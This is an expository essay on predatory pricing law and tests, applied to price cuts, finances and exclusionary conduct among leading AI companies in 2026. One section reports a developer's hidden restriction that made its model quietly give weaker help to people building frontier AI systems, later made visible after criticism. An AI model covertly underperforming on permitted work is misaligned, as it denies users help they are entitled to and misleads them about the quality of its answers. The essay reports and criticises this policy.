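
The incumbent's best price is 60 if it expects the rival to stay. Any of the three lower prices would drive the rival out, and the incumbent could then raise its price back to 80 and earn 4,000 a year more than by sharing the market.

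### Areeda and Turner's rule

American courts used to decide predation cases with phrases such as "ruinous competition". Areeda and Turner (1975), in *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, called these empty formulas and proposed comparing the price with the seller's costs. In a competitive market, price tends toward marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, so they saw no reason to punish a firm for charging that much. Because marginal cost rarely appears in a firm's accounts, they suggested using average variable cost, the costs that change with output divided by the number of units. If average variable cost is 20, for example, a price of 15 is predatory under this test.

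Areeda and Turner knew that their test would allow some pricing that excludes rivals. They described a monopolist with an average cost of 80 that could charge 100 but charges 90, because an entrant's average cost would be 91. They accepted that such a firm is probably giving up profit to keep rivals out, but still wanted the price to be lawful because they thought predation was unlikely and feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage ordinary price cuts.

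The rule is hard to apply. *Predatory Pricing and Mayor Mamdani's Discount Grocery Stores* (Hovenkamp, 2026) points out that if a store sells 100 products and a competitor complains about ten of them, someone has to decide how much of the wage bill belongs to those ten. The answer also depends on which costs count as variable. In the price war described earlier, the incumbent's price of 35 is below average variable cost if it rents its plant by the period, but far above it if it owns the plant. Where an additional unit costs almost nothing, as with software, hardly any positive price would break the rule.

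### American law: a price below cost and likely recoupment

The US Supreme Court accepted the Chicago view of predation in *Matsushita* (1986). American television makers had accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for two decades to sell cheaply in the United States. The Court wrote that such schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Bolton and colleagues trace this belief to McGee's article and to a 1969 dissertation by Roland Koller. Koller examined 23 cases with informative trial records and found that firms had attempted predation in seven and succeeded in four.

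In *Brooke Group* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes below cost to force Liggett to raise its own prices. The Court held that a plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and that the seller had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. Liggett had evidence of 18 months of below-cost sales, but it lost on recoupment because Brown & Williamson had only about 12 percent of the cigarette market and could not have raised prices without the other manufacturers' cooperation.

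The Court didn't choose a measure of cost, but according to Hovenkamp, nearly every federal court that has faced the question has adopted average variable cost. He adds that almost no plaintiff has won a predatory pricing case since 1993.

In the example, even the price of 15 may be lawful under *Brooke Group*. Charging that price for a year costs the incumbent 4,050 compared with sharing the market at a price of 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, one year of monopoly afterward is worth 3,600 and two years are worth 6,840. The plaintiff therefore loses if a new rival is likely to arrive after one year of monopoly, because the incumbent would not recoup its loss.

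A recent case shows why the recoupment requirement can be sensible. New York City plans to open five subsidized grocery stores and sell basic foods there at a 30 percent discount. A coalition representing 1,000 minority-owned bodegas and supermarkets sued to stop the plan (CBS News, *Coalition of minority-owned bodegas, supermarkets sues to stop Mayor Mamdani's city-run grocery*). Grocery stores have profit margins of 1 to 3 percent, so the discounted prices would almost certainly be below cost. On November 20, 2026, a federal court denied relief because the plaintiffs had not shown that recoupment was likely. Some nearby shops may well close, but New York has about 1,000 supermarkets and 13,000 bodegas, so five stores can't gain a monopoly.

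Plaintiffs who cannot show a price below cost sometimes challenge bundles instead. In July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the audience-measurement company Nielsen. The court found that Nielsen probably charged so much for one ratings product on its own that a radio company had to buy a discounted bundle. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Nielsen asks the Supreme Court to decide whether a seller can be liable for such pricing when nobody alleges that its prices were below cost.

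### European law: a price below cost, sometimes with a plan

European Union law on predatory pricing applies only to firms that already dominate a market. The basic rule comes from a 1991 judgment against AKZO, a Dutch chemical company that had threatened a small British competitor and cut prices to that competitor's customers. A price below average variable cost is predatory. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is predatory if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. A price above average total cost is not predatory.

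In the example, 15 is therefore unlawful, 50 is lawful, and 30 depends on whether there was a plan. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Tetra Pak* (1996) and *France Télécom* (2009) that authorities need not prove recoupment was possible, so a dominant firm that charged 15 would break the law even if a new rival were certain to arrive the next year. Requiring dominance rules out some of the same cases as requiring recoupment, since a firm with little market power would struggle to recoup its losses, but it does not test whether new firms could enter later.

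On September 3, 2026, the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on how dominant firms can unlawfully exclude competitors and withdrew its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities. The *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) keep the *AKZO* rule but often replace its two cost measures with average avoidable cost and long-run average incremental cost. Average avoidable cost is what the firm would have saved per unit by not producing the additional output. Long-run average incremental cost also includes the product's own fixed and sunk costs, such as development costs.

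Suppose the incumbent could have rented out some of its equipment for 900 if it had kept selling 80 units instead of cutting its price to 30 and selling 140. Each of the 60 extra units then has an avoidable cost of 35, with 20 for production and 15 for lost rent. The price of 30 is now below the lower of the two cost levels, so the Commission would not need to prove a plan.

The Commission used long-run incremental cost against Qualcomm, whose chips were expensive to develop but cheap to make. Qualcomm argued that the chips in question made up only 0.7 percent of the market, according to Digital Watch's *Qualcomm fined €238.7 million in EU antitrust case*. In September 2024, the EU's General Court upheld almost the whole decision, changing only the fine, which it cut from €242 million to €238.7 million. Qualcomm has appealed to the Court of Justice, according to a 2025 notice on EUR-Lex.

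These comparisons are versions of the equally efficient competitor test, which determines whether a firm with the dominant firm's costs would lose money at the dominant firm's prices. A dominant firm can check in advance whether a price is lawful, because the test depends on its own costs and not on its rivals', which it usually doesn't know. But the test doesn't protect less efficient rivals, even though they can benefit buyers. In the example, the higher-cost rival's entry makes it worthwhile for the incumbent to cut its price from 80 to 60. The incumbent can then lawfully drive the rival out by charging 50.

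The European Commission accepts this point for conduct other than pricing, especially in digital markets where a newcomer needs users or data before it can match the incumbent. In its July 2026 ruling on Google's Android operating system, the Court of Justice held that assessing the conduct by reference to an equally efficient competitor would make no sense. The guidelines still normally use a price-cost test for predatory pricing.

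White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes the final guidelines as a compromise, after critics objected to a 2024 draft that relied more on presumptions of harm. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, argues that the Commission still has considerable discretion to treat vigorous competition as unlawful. In predation cases, most of that discretion lies in choosing the measure of cost and deciding whether there was a plan.

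### Would the price pay if the rival stayed?

In 1981, Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed testing whether the firm's conduct would have been its most profitable choice if the rival were going to remain viable. In the example, a price of 60 passes and the other three fail. A price of 50 is profitable and would pass a comparison with cost, but it fails this test because it earns 200 less than the incumbent could make with the rival still there.

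The test requires estimating what would have happened at prices the firm never charged, and a small mistake can change the result. Suppose the incumbent actually loses four sales, not two, each time it raises its price by 1. It still sells 80 units at a price of 60, but 50 is now its most profitable price even if the rival stays. An expert who underestimated buyers' sensitivity to price would wrongly accuse the firm of predation.

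In 1997, Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan proposed testing whether an incumbent's action would be profitable if the rival's chance of leaving were held constant, instead of set to zero. Suppose a machine costs 100 and will bring in 80 if the rival stays or 160 if it leaves, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of leaving whatever the incumbent does. The purchase should pass because it doesn't affect the rival, but it would fail if the rival were assumed certain to stay. It passes Cabral and Riordan's test because the machine brings in 120 on average.

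The US government used a sacrifice test against American Airlines. One of its calculations compared the additional revenue from American's expansion with the additional cost. In the example, cutting the price from 60 to 50 raises revenue by 200 and costs by 400, so the cut fails the test even though 50 is above average total cost. An appeals court rejected the government's calculations in 2003 because they did not properly measure average variable cost.

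Steven Salop has objected that sacrificing profit is not a reliable sign of harm to consumers. The incumbents in Edlin and colleagues' experiment, for instance, could exclude a rival at their most profitable price. A firm may also give up profit to remove a rival and then never manage to raise its price.

### Freezing the price, or proving a strategy

Aaron Edlin proposed in 2002 that courts stop comparing prices with costs when a monopolist responds to entry. Under his rule, if an entrant offered buyers a substantial discount, say 20 percent, the monopolist could not substantially cut its own prices for 12 to 18 months. The court would need to know only the prices, the dates and whether the incumbent was dominant.

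In the example, the entrant's price of 60 is 25 percent below 80, so the freeze would bar the incumbent from charging any of the four prices in the table. It could not charge 50 to drive out the rival, but it also could not charge 60, which is ordinary competition. Edlin intended the freeze to make the incumbent charge less before anyone enters. If the incumbent charged 70 while it was alone, it would earn 5,000 instead of 5,200, and an entrant at 60 would be only 14 percent cheaper, so the freeze would not apply. But the freeze may also protect an inefficient entrant, as a similar rule did in the Hamburg experiment.

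Bolton and colleagues would instead ask the plaintiff for more evidence. The plaintiff would have to show that the market's structure makes predation feasible, that the firm followed a recognized predatory strategy, that it would probably recoup its losses, and that its price was below cost, preferably incremental cost. To prove financial predation, for example, the plaintiff would need evidence that the victim depended on outside lenders. The firm could answer that the low price was a reasonable defensive response or that it expanded the market efficiently. This approach should produce fewer false accusations, but trials would be long and expensive, and profitable exclusion at a price of 50 would remain lawful.

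| Test | 60 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areeda and Turner | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Predatory |
| *Brooke Group*, with average variable cost | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Predatory if recoupment is likely |
| *AKZO* | Lawful | Lawful | Predatory if there is a plan | Predatory |
| Ordover and Willig | Lawful | Predatory | Predatory | Predatory |
| Edlin's freeze | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
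| Bolton and colleagues | Lawful | Lawful | Depends on incremental cost, strategy and recoupment | Predatory if strategy and recoupment are shown |

### Sacrifice tests when firms learn by doing

The example leaves out learning by doing. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* applies five tests for predation to the learning model described earlier. Three match the rules already discussed, under which a firm must ignore gains from the rival's exit, gains from denying the rival experience, or all future gains. The other two come from Ordover and Willig and from Cabral and Riordan.

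Under all five tests, the leader's very low prices are predatory in the aggressive equilibrium, where the follower may leave. In the accommodating equilibrium, no firm is driven out, and no price is predatory under the three tests that concern the rival's exit. Under the other two, both firms' prices are predatory at the start, when, to gain experience, each charges about 5 for a unit that costs 10. Under these two tests, even a price of 5.32 for a unit that costs 3.25 can count as predatory, and so can the prices of small firms as well as leaders.

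The next table shows how buyers fare when firms must obey a test. It omits a third equilibrium between the two shown. It also omits the exit test because its results nearly match those of Ordover and Willig's test.

| Test enforced | Buyers' total gain, aggressive equilibrium | Buyers' total gain, accommodating equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.2 | 109.1 |
| Ordover and Willig | 98.1 | 109.1 |
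| Cabral and Riordan | 98.8 | 109.1 |
| No gains from denying the rival experience | Does not occur | 102.1 |
| No future gains | Does not occur | 59.7 |

The Ordover–Willig and Cabral–Riordan tests do no harm in the accommodating equilibrium. In the aggressive equilibrium, they weaken early price competition, but a monopoly is still the likely result, so buyers lose on balance.

The rule against gains from denying experience eliminates the aggressive equilibrium. If the market would otherwise have been in that equilibrium, buyers' long-run gain per period rises from 2.0 to 5.5, and the total for buyers and firms rises from 110.3 to 119.7. Buyers still lose about 2 percent overall because they no longer get the very low early prices. If the market would have been accommodating anyway, they lose about 6 percent, with no long-run gain to offset the loss. These figures come from one set of assumptions,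 and the rule should look better where firms compete less fiercely for early sales.

### What documents add

Documents matter most when the price alone does not settle the case. Under *AKZO*, a price between average variable cost and average total cost is unlawful if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The European Commission accepts emails, presentations, meeting notes and threats as direct evidence of such a plan. It also accepts indirect evidence, such as how long the low prices lasted and whether the firm offered them only to particular customers. Qualcomm argued that outside factors had affected its rival Icera. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU General Court Upholds Qualcomm’s Strategic Predation as Abusive in Landmark Ruling*, the court held that these factors could not change the result once the Commission had found prices below cost and an intention to eliminate Icera.

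American courts give intent much less weight. In *Brooke Group*, Brown & Williamson's documents supported the claim that it wanted to discipline Liggett. The Supreme Court held that even malice toward a competitor does not establish predatory pricing unless prices were below cost and the company was likely to recoup its losses.

Hostile language calls for caution because a manager who writes "we will bury them" may still be planning to charge the more profitable price of 60. A profit forecast is more informative. Suppose a manager forecasts a profit of 1,200 at a price of 60 and 1,000 at 50, but recommends 50 because the rival should be gone by the end of the year. A court could then answer Ordover and Willig's question without an expert's estimate of demand. In the American Airlines case, the government quoted the chief executive as saying there was no point in giving up profit unless the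 small airlines were going to leave.

The absence of documents showing predatory intent proves little, because firms that know courts will read their emails write fewer revealing ones. Courts that rely on such documents therefore tend to catch careless firms more than predatory ones.

### Wrongly punished price cuts and missed predation

The standard example of a wrongly punished price cut is *Utah Pie* (1967). A local company with 66.5 percent of frozen pie sales in Salt Lake City sued three national firms that had cut their prices. Its share fell to 34 percent and later recovered to about 45 percent, and it made a profit throughout. The Supreme Court ruled for the local company. *The Oldest Antitrust Attacks on Low Prices* (Hovenkamp, 2026) argues that the Court had condemned competition that was breaking up a local monopoly.

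How strict a test should be depends partly on how common predation is. Suppose dominant firms make 1,000 steep price cuts after rivals enter. A broad test catches 80 percent of the predatory cuts and condemns 10 percent of the innocent ones, while a narrow test catches 30 percent and condemns 1 percent.

| Share of cuts that are predatory | Additional predators the broad test catches | Additional innocent firms it condemns |
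|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 86 |
| 20% | 100 | 72 |

If 5 percent of the price cuts are predatory, the broad test is better only if missing a predator does at least 3.4 times as much harm as punishing an innocent firm. If 20 percent are predatory, the broad test is better even if missing a predator does somewhat less harm than punishing an innocent firm. The case for the narrow American rule therefore depends heavily on the Supreme Court's belief that predation is rare.

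The evidence for that belief is poor. A later study by Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases from 1940 to 1982, whereas Koller found it in seven of 23. Both figures come from court cases, so they have the biases described earlier. Bolton and colleagues add that most of Koller's cases came after 1936, when American law treated many local price cuts by large firms as nearly automatic violations. If that law deterred predators, Koller's low count does not show that predation would stay rare under a more permissive rule.

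Hovenkamp points out that no court has condemned a large internet company for predatory pricing. He takes this partly as a sign that the accusations are weak, and notes that the government's case against Amazon did not include a predatory pricing claim. But government lawyers who know that almost all such claims fail would probably leave one out even if it were true.

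## Whether leading AI companies have reason to exclude rivals

Predation makes sense for a firm that has market power, can give up profit for longer than its rival, and can earn the money back once the rival is gone. The companies that build the most capable AI models cut their prices repeatedly in 2026, and at least one of them is losing billions of dollars a quarter. The price cuts and losses could be signs of predation or of ordinary competition in an expensive, fast-growing industry.

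### Three large sellers

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40 percent of the $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. These shares alone put the Herfindahl index at 2,770, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in American merger guidelines. But no company has the 50 percent share at which European courts presume dominance, and the lead is insecure. Anthropic displaced OpenAI as the largest seller within about two years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked several of its models.

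Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes the small number of sellers to the cost of developing a model. Even Apple chose Google's models instead of spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its own. This resembles Bain's blockaded entry, in which incumbents don't have to do anything to keep newcomers out. A leading AI company that wanted to exclude someone would therefore more likely target a company already in the market, or one that builds on its models.

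### A summer of price cuts

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. On June 11, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* reported that OpenAI was considering lower prices because it expected Anthropic to cut its own. Google had just cut the price of its cheapest AI subscription, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) lists the price cuts those two companies then made.

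| Date in 2026 | Company | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| June | Google | Cuts its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month |
| July 30 | OpenAI | Cuts the small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent |
| August 10 | Anthropic | Makes Claude Sonnet 5's temporary launch price permanent |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol by about 20 percent for three months |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Launches Fable 5.1 with a 75 percent lower charge for rereading earlier text |
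| September 22 | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Sol at half of GPT-5.6 Sol's discounted price |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Launches Opus 5.5, which costs 40 to 60 percent less to use than Opus 5 |

The September 1 cut lowered a typical coding customer's bill by 70 to 75 percent, even though Anthropic left its other prices for Fable unchanged. The effect was this large because an AI agent that writes code rereads the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that this rereading makes up 96 to 99 percent of what users spend on tokens.

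Low switching costs give each company a reason to cut prices even if it expects every rival to survive. Woolf explains that programmers can try a different model by changing one setting. OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price also responded to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models anyone can download and run. At the old price, Luna would have been a worse buy than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

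Suppose OpenAI sells a batch of work for $1 and spends 10 cents running it. If it cuts the price to 20 cents, its margin falls from 90 cents to 10, so it has to sell nine times as much to make the same profit. But if most of its customers were about to move to DeepSeek, OpenAI could no longer earn the old profit, and 20 cents might be its most profitable price even if every rival stayed in the market. The cut would then not sacrifice profit, so it would not be predatory under Ordover and Willig's test.

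Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both said their September price cuts passed on savings from more efficient models. Outsiders can't check how much of each cut the savings cover. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from their models, but that technology markets have traditionally worked this way.

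### Which company is losing money

OpenAI made an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Its revenue was about $10 billion, so it spent roughly $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Much of an AI company's spending goes on research and on training future models, and OpenAI would not save that money by selling fewer tokens today. The loss therefore doesn't show that OpenAI sells below cost in the sense that matters to a court.

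Anthropic's accounts look healthier. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its planned public share offering. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing power than it received in revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $11.6 billion and it spent $5.6 billion on computing power. It reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year, mostly from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Excluding that and some other non-cash items, it made an operating profit of 10 percent of revenue.

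On average, then, Anthropic's prices more than cover its largest cost. It could still be selling a particular product at a loss, as Qualcomm did with its chips for mobile internet devices. But of the two companies, the one with the larger share of business customers is profitable, while the other is losing money. This pattern fits a challenger spending heavily to catch up better than an incumbent preying on a smaller rival.

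### Whether prices will rise later

A common argument is that investors are subsidizing AI and that prices will rise once customers depend on it. AI products do need to bring in an additional $650 billion a year for the industry's infrastructure investment to earn a 10 percent return, according to a JPMorgan estimate cited by Brookings.

Revenue can also rise without higher prices. In data from Vercel, a company that connects developers to many AI models, the average cost of a token had fallen to 43 percent of its April level by October 2026, while total spending had risen. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave up planned price increases. Each had offered a temporary discount that summer, but Anthropic made its discount permanent, and OpenAI replaced its own after a month with a better offer.

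Open-weight models limit how far prices could rise even if a large competitor went out of business. Suppose two companies have equally good models. A task costs 4 to run and sells for 5, and each company handles 50 tasks a quarter and makes a profit of 50. Buyers can also run an open-weight model at a cost of 4, but its answers are worth 3 less to them. If one company drives out the other, it can charge at most 7 before its customers switch to the open-weight model. Its profit is then 300 a quarter, or 250 more than before. If the open-weight model's answers are worth only 1 less, the survivor can't charge more than 5, and its profit rises by 50 a quarter because it has twice as many customers.

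Now suppose a price war at 3 costs each company 100 a quarter compared with peace. The next table ignores discounting.

| Length of price war | Sacrifice | Quarters to recoup if the open model is worth 3 less | Quarters to recoup if it is worth 1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 100 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 4 quarters | 400 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 11 quarters | 1,100 | 4.4 | 22 |

The difference in quality between open and closed models seems to be small for some work. Brookings describes GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as similar to American models at coding and much cheaper to use. It also notes that large businesses rarely use Chinese open models for their own software, while start-ups welcome them. A company that drove out its closed rivals might therefore be able to raise prices for large businesses but not for start-ups.

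More open models may come from companies that don't need to profit from them. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that the chipmaker Nvidia can offer powerful models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips. Nvidia gains from this even if Anthropic stays in business, so its low price would not be predatory. It would still make recoupment harder for everyone else.

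### Who could outlast whom

Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expected the company's share sale to raise another $100 billion. If Anthropic started losing as much each quarter as OpenAI does, the $122 billion alone would last about 11 quarters. As the table shows, a war of that length would be worthwhile only if the survivor could charge much more than the open models cost.

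But Anthropic's cash is a less reliable defense than it seems, because the company has promised to spend far more. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power, 70 percent of which ($441 billion) Anthropic can't cancel. A price war would reduce its revenue but not these bills. Bolton and Scharfstein's theory also suggests that an attack would do the most damage just before investors decide whether to provide more money. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they cut their prices. Yet OpenAI also needs outside investors and loses more money, so it would be poorly placed to start a price war. Google, which can pay for AI from its advertising profits, has the most financial resources of the three.

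McGee's point about the failed rival's plant applies strongly to AI companies. If one went bankrupt, other companies would hire its researchers and rent its data centers, and another large company could buy its models and run them the same week. To remove the competition for good, the surviving company would probably have to buy these assets itself, and competition authorities might object.

### Data centers as a commitment

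The $441 billion that Anthropic can't avoid paying is about six and a half years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. In Dixit's model, capacity deters entry when the incumbent has already sunk the cost of it and rivals can see the capacity. Both conditions partly hold, because Anthropic has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, and its prospectus discloses the contracts. A newcomer should expect Anthropic to accept low prices rather than leave so much computing power idle. But Anthropic could rent unused capacity to others, which weakens the commitment.

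Growing demand is a simpler explanation for the contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, and the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in about nine months. The useful test, as with DuPont's titanium dioxide plant, is whether the investment would be worthwhile if every rival expanded anyway. It would be for a company that expects even a fraction of that growth to continue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks it will need still more.

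If the contracts are meant to deter rivals, they have had little effect on the largest ones. Brookings cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would invest $610 billion in 2026, about three times as much as two years earlier. The contracts could still hurt smaller developers if chips or electricity became scarce, because each long-term reservation by a large company would leave less for them.

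### When models help to build models

In the learning-by-doing models described earlier, a firm may cut its price to gain experience and deny it to a rival. AI companies have another, possibly stronger, way to keep an early lead, because they use their models to develop better ones. Mowshowitz reads this kind of "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works, a small lead could grow, and excluding a close competitor would be worth much more than current profits suggest.

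Knowledge also spreads quickly in this industry. The investment analyst Mary Meeker, whom Brookings cites, argues that any competitor with enough resources soon copies an innovation. A company learns to automate research mostly by using its own model, so undercutting a rival's prices isn't enough to deny the rival that experience. The company can interfere more directly by refusing to let the rival use its model.

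### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs* named a strategy in which a firm excludes or weakens competitors by making their inputs, access to customers or legal compliance more expensive. The firm doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive its rivals out of the market, and it starts to profit immediately.

In the numerical market used throughout, two firms with unit costs of 40 earn 400 each. If the incumbent can raise its rival's unit cost to 52, the rival cuts its output from 20 to 12 and the incumbent expands from 20 to 24. The price rises from 60 to 64. The incumbent earns 576 and the rival 144. The usual tests for predatory pricing would not detect this, because the incumbent has raised its price.

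The incumbent can gain even if the same measure raises its own costs. If its unit cost rises by 3 while the rival's rises by 12, it still earns 484. In this market, the incumbent's profit increases whenever the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model available to the public, on June 9, 2026. Anthropic had decided that the model should give weaker help to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them.

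The company disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety testing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. The restriction covered requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing specialized chips. Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

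Fable had three other restrictions, on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When a request triggered one of these, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic listed these three in its launch announcement but left out the hidden restriction.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. In the same passage, it noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It wrote that enforcing this ban through the model itself would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

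Critics saw the policy as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a visible restriction, as it had for biology, and described the hidden one as a tactic to entrench its position.

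Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy within two days and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It explained, as reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and wrongly affect fewer people. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version to release the model quickly.

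Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Under the June 11 revision of its *System Card* (2026), requests about frontier development in Anthropic's apps are visibly switched to an Opus model, while software developers who connect to Fable directly receive a refusal with a reason. The company also warned that the safeguard would now catch more innocent requests. Nolan reports that in September it applied the same level of protection to the cheaper Opus 5.5.

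Anthropic would have behaved in much the same way whether its motive was safety or competition, since the developers it worried about were also its competitors. Either way, it gave up little directly, because the restriction affected so little traffic. Secrecy is harder to justify on safety grounds. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that if hidden restrictions were more effective, biology would have been the more urgent place to use them. But a company intent on secret sabotage would be unlikely to have described it in a public document, although outsiders might have struggled to find it otherwise.

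The restriction was also poorly suited to hindering Anthropic's main rivals, because OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own to help with their research. The developers with most to lose were academics, start-ups and open-model builders who had no equivalent. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls this "pulling up of the ladder". An exemption for competitors with good safeguards would help distinguish a safety motive from a competitive one, because it would serve the first and defeat the second. Anthropic was already planning a similar exemption for vetted biologists.

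### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. One innocent reason is that a company would have less incentive to spend billions on a model if others could cheaply copy it by training on its answers. But Anthropic's commercial terms, as Brookings quotes them, cover any "competing product or service". Anthropic now sells programming and legal research tools, so the terms could also bar customers from building such tools on Claude.

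Brookings describes three cases in which Anthropic cut off a company. In 2025 it stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool, when OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the same customers. Later that year it cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked Elon Musk's company xAI, which was using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

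Cutting off a customer is profitable only if enough of its users switch to the supplier's own product. If the customer moves to another model instead, the supplier loses a buyer and the rival product survives. Brookings thinks this is the likely outcome at present, because Google's and OpenAI's models are about as good for coding and Chinese open models are cheap. The threat of a cutoff may exclude rivals more effectively than an actual cutoff, because a start-up that expects to lose its supplier as soon as it succeeds may never raise the money to begin, and it would not be counted among the firms harmed.

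American law gives such a start-up little protection, because it often allows even a monopolist to refuse to deal with a competitor. Brookings favors a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers.

### Chatbots on WhatsApp

The most advanced antitrust case of this kind concerns Meta, which has a small share of the market for AI models but owns WhatsApp, one of Europe's main messaging apps. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude rival AI assistants, which left users with only Meta's own. After the European Commission began to investigate, Meta offered to readmit rivals for a fee.

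On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues, for up to three years. Meta had five days to comply (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for.

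The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that the fee gave them meaningful access. The order is temporary and is not a final finding that Meta broke the law. Meta's complaint would be stronger if the fee only covered the cost of carrying rivals' messages. But the case shows that a company can exclude AI rivals without leading in AI, if it controls something they need to reach users.

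### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Legislation can raise rivals' costs too. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. AI safety rules could attract a similar mix of supporters. If every developer had to pay for the same audit, it would cost a small company far more per customer than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI, so a large company could profit from the rule even if it supported it sincerely.

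Whether an incumbent profits from a rule depends on how lawmakers write it. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most of the burden falls on incumbents. In the numerical example, a rule that raised both firms' unit costs by 12 would cut each one's profit from 400 to 256, so an incumbent with purely commercial motives would oppose it.

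The same question arises about slowing AI down. In September 2026 Amodei published a plan to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported it. A limit on the most advanced models restricts the leading companies first and gives open-weight developers a chance to catch up, though a skeptic could say that the two leaders would like to stop racing each other while they are ahead. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to take part. A company would insist on that whether it feared losing its influence over a dangerous technology or wanted to keep its lead.

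## Pricing algorithms and AI agents that drive out competitors in simulated markets

A company's motives are often hard to establish, but pricing software may be designed only to raise a score its owner chose. If such software still learns to drive rivals out, optimization alone can exclude competitors without anyone intending it. Researchers can test for this in simulated markets, where they set every firm's costs, see every price and decide whether a firm can leave.

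### Software that learns to exclude

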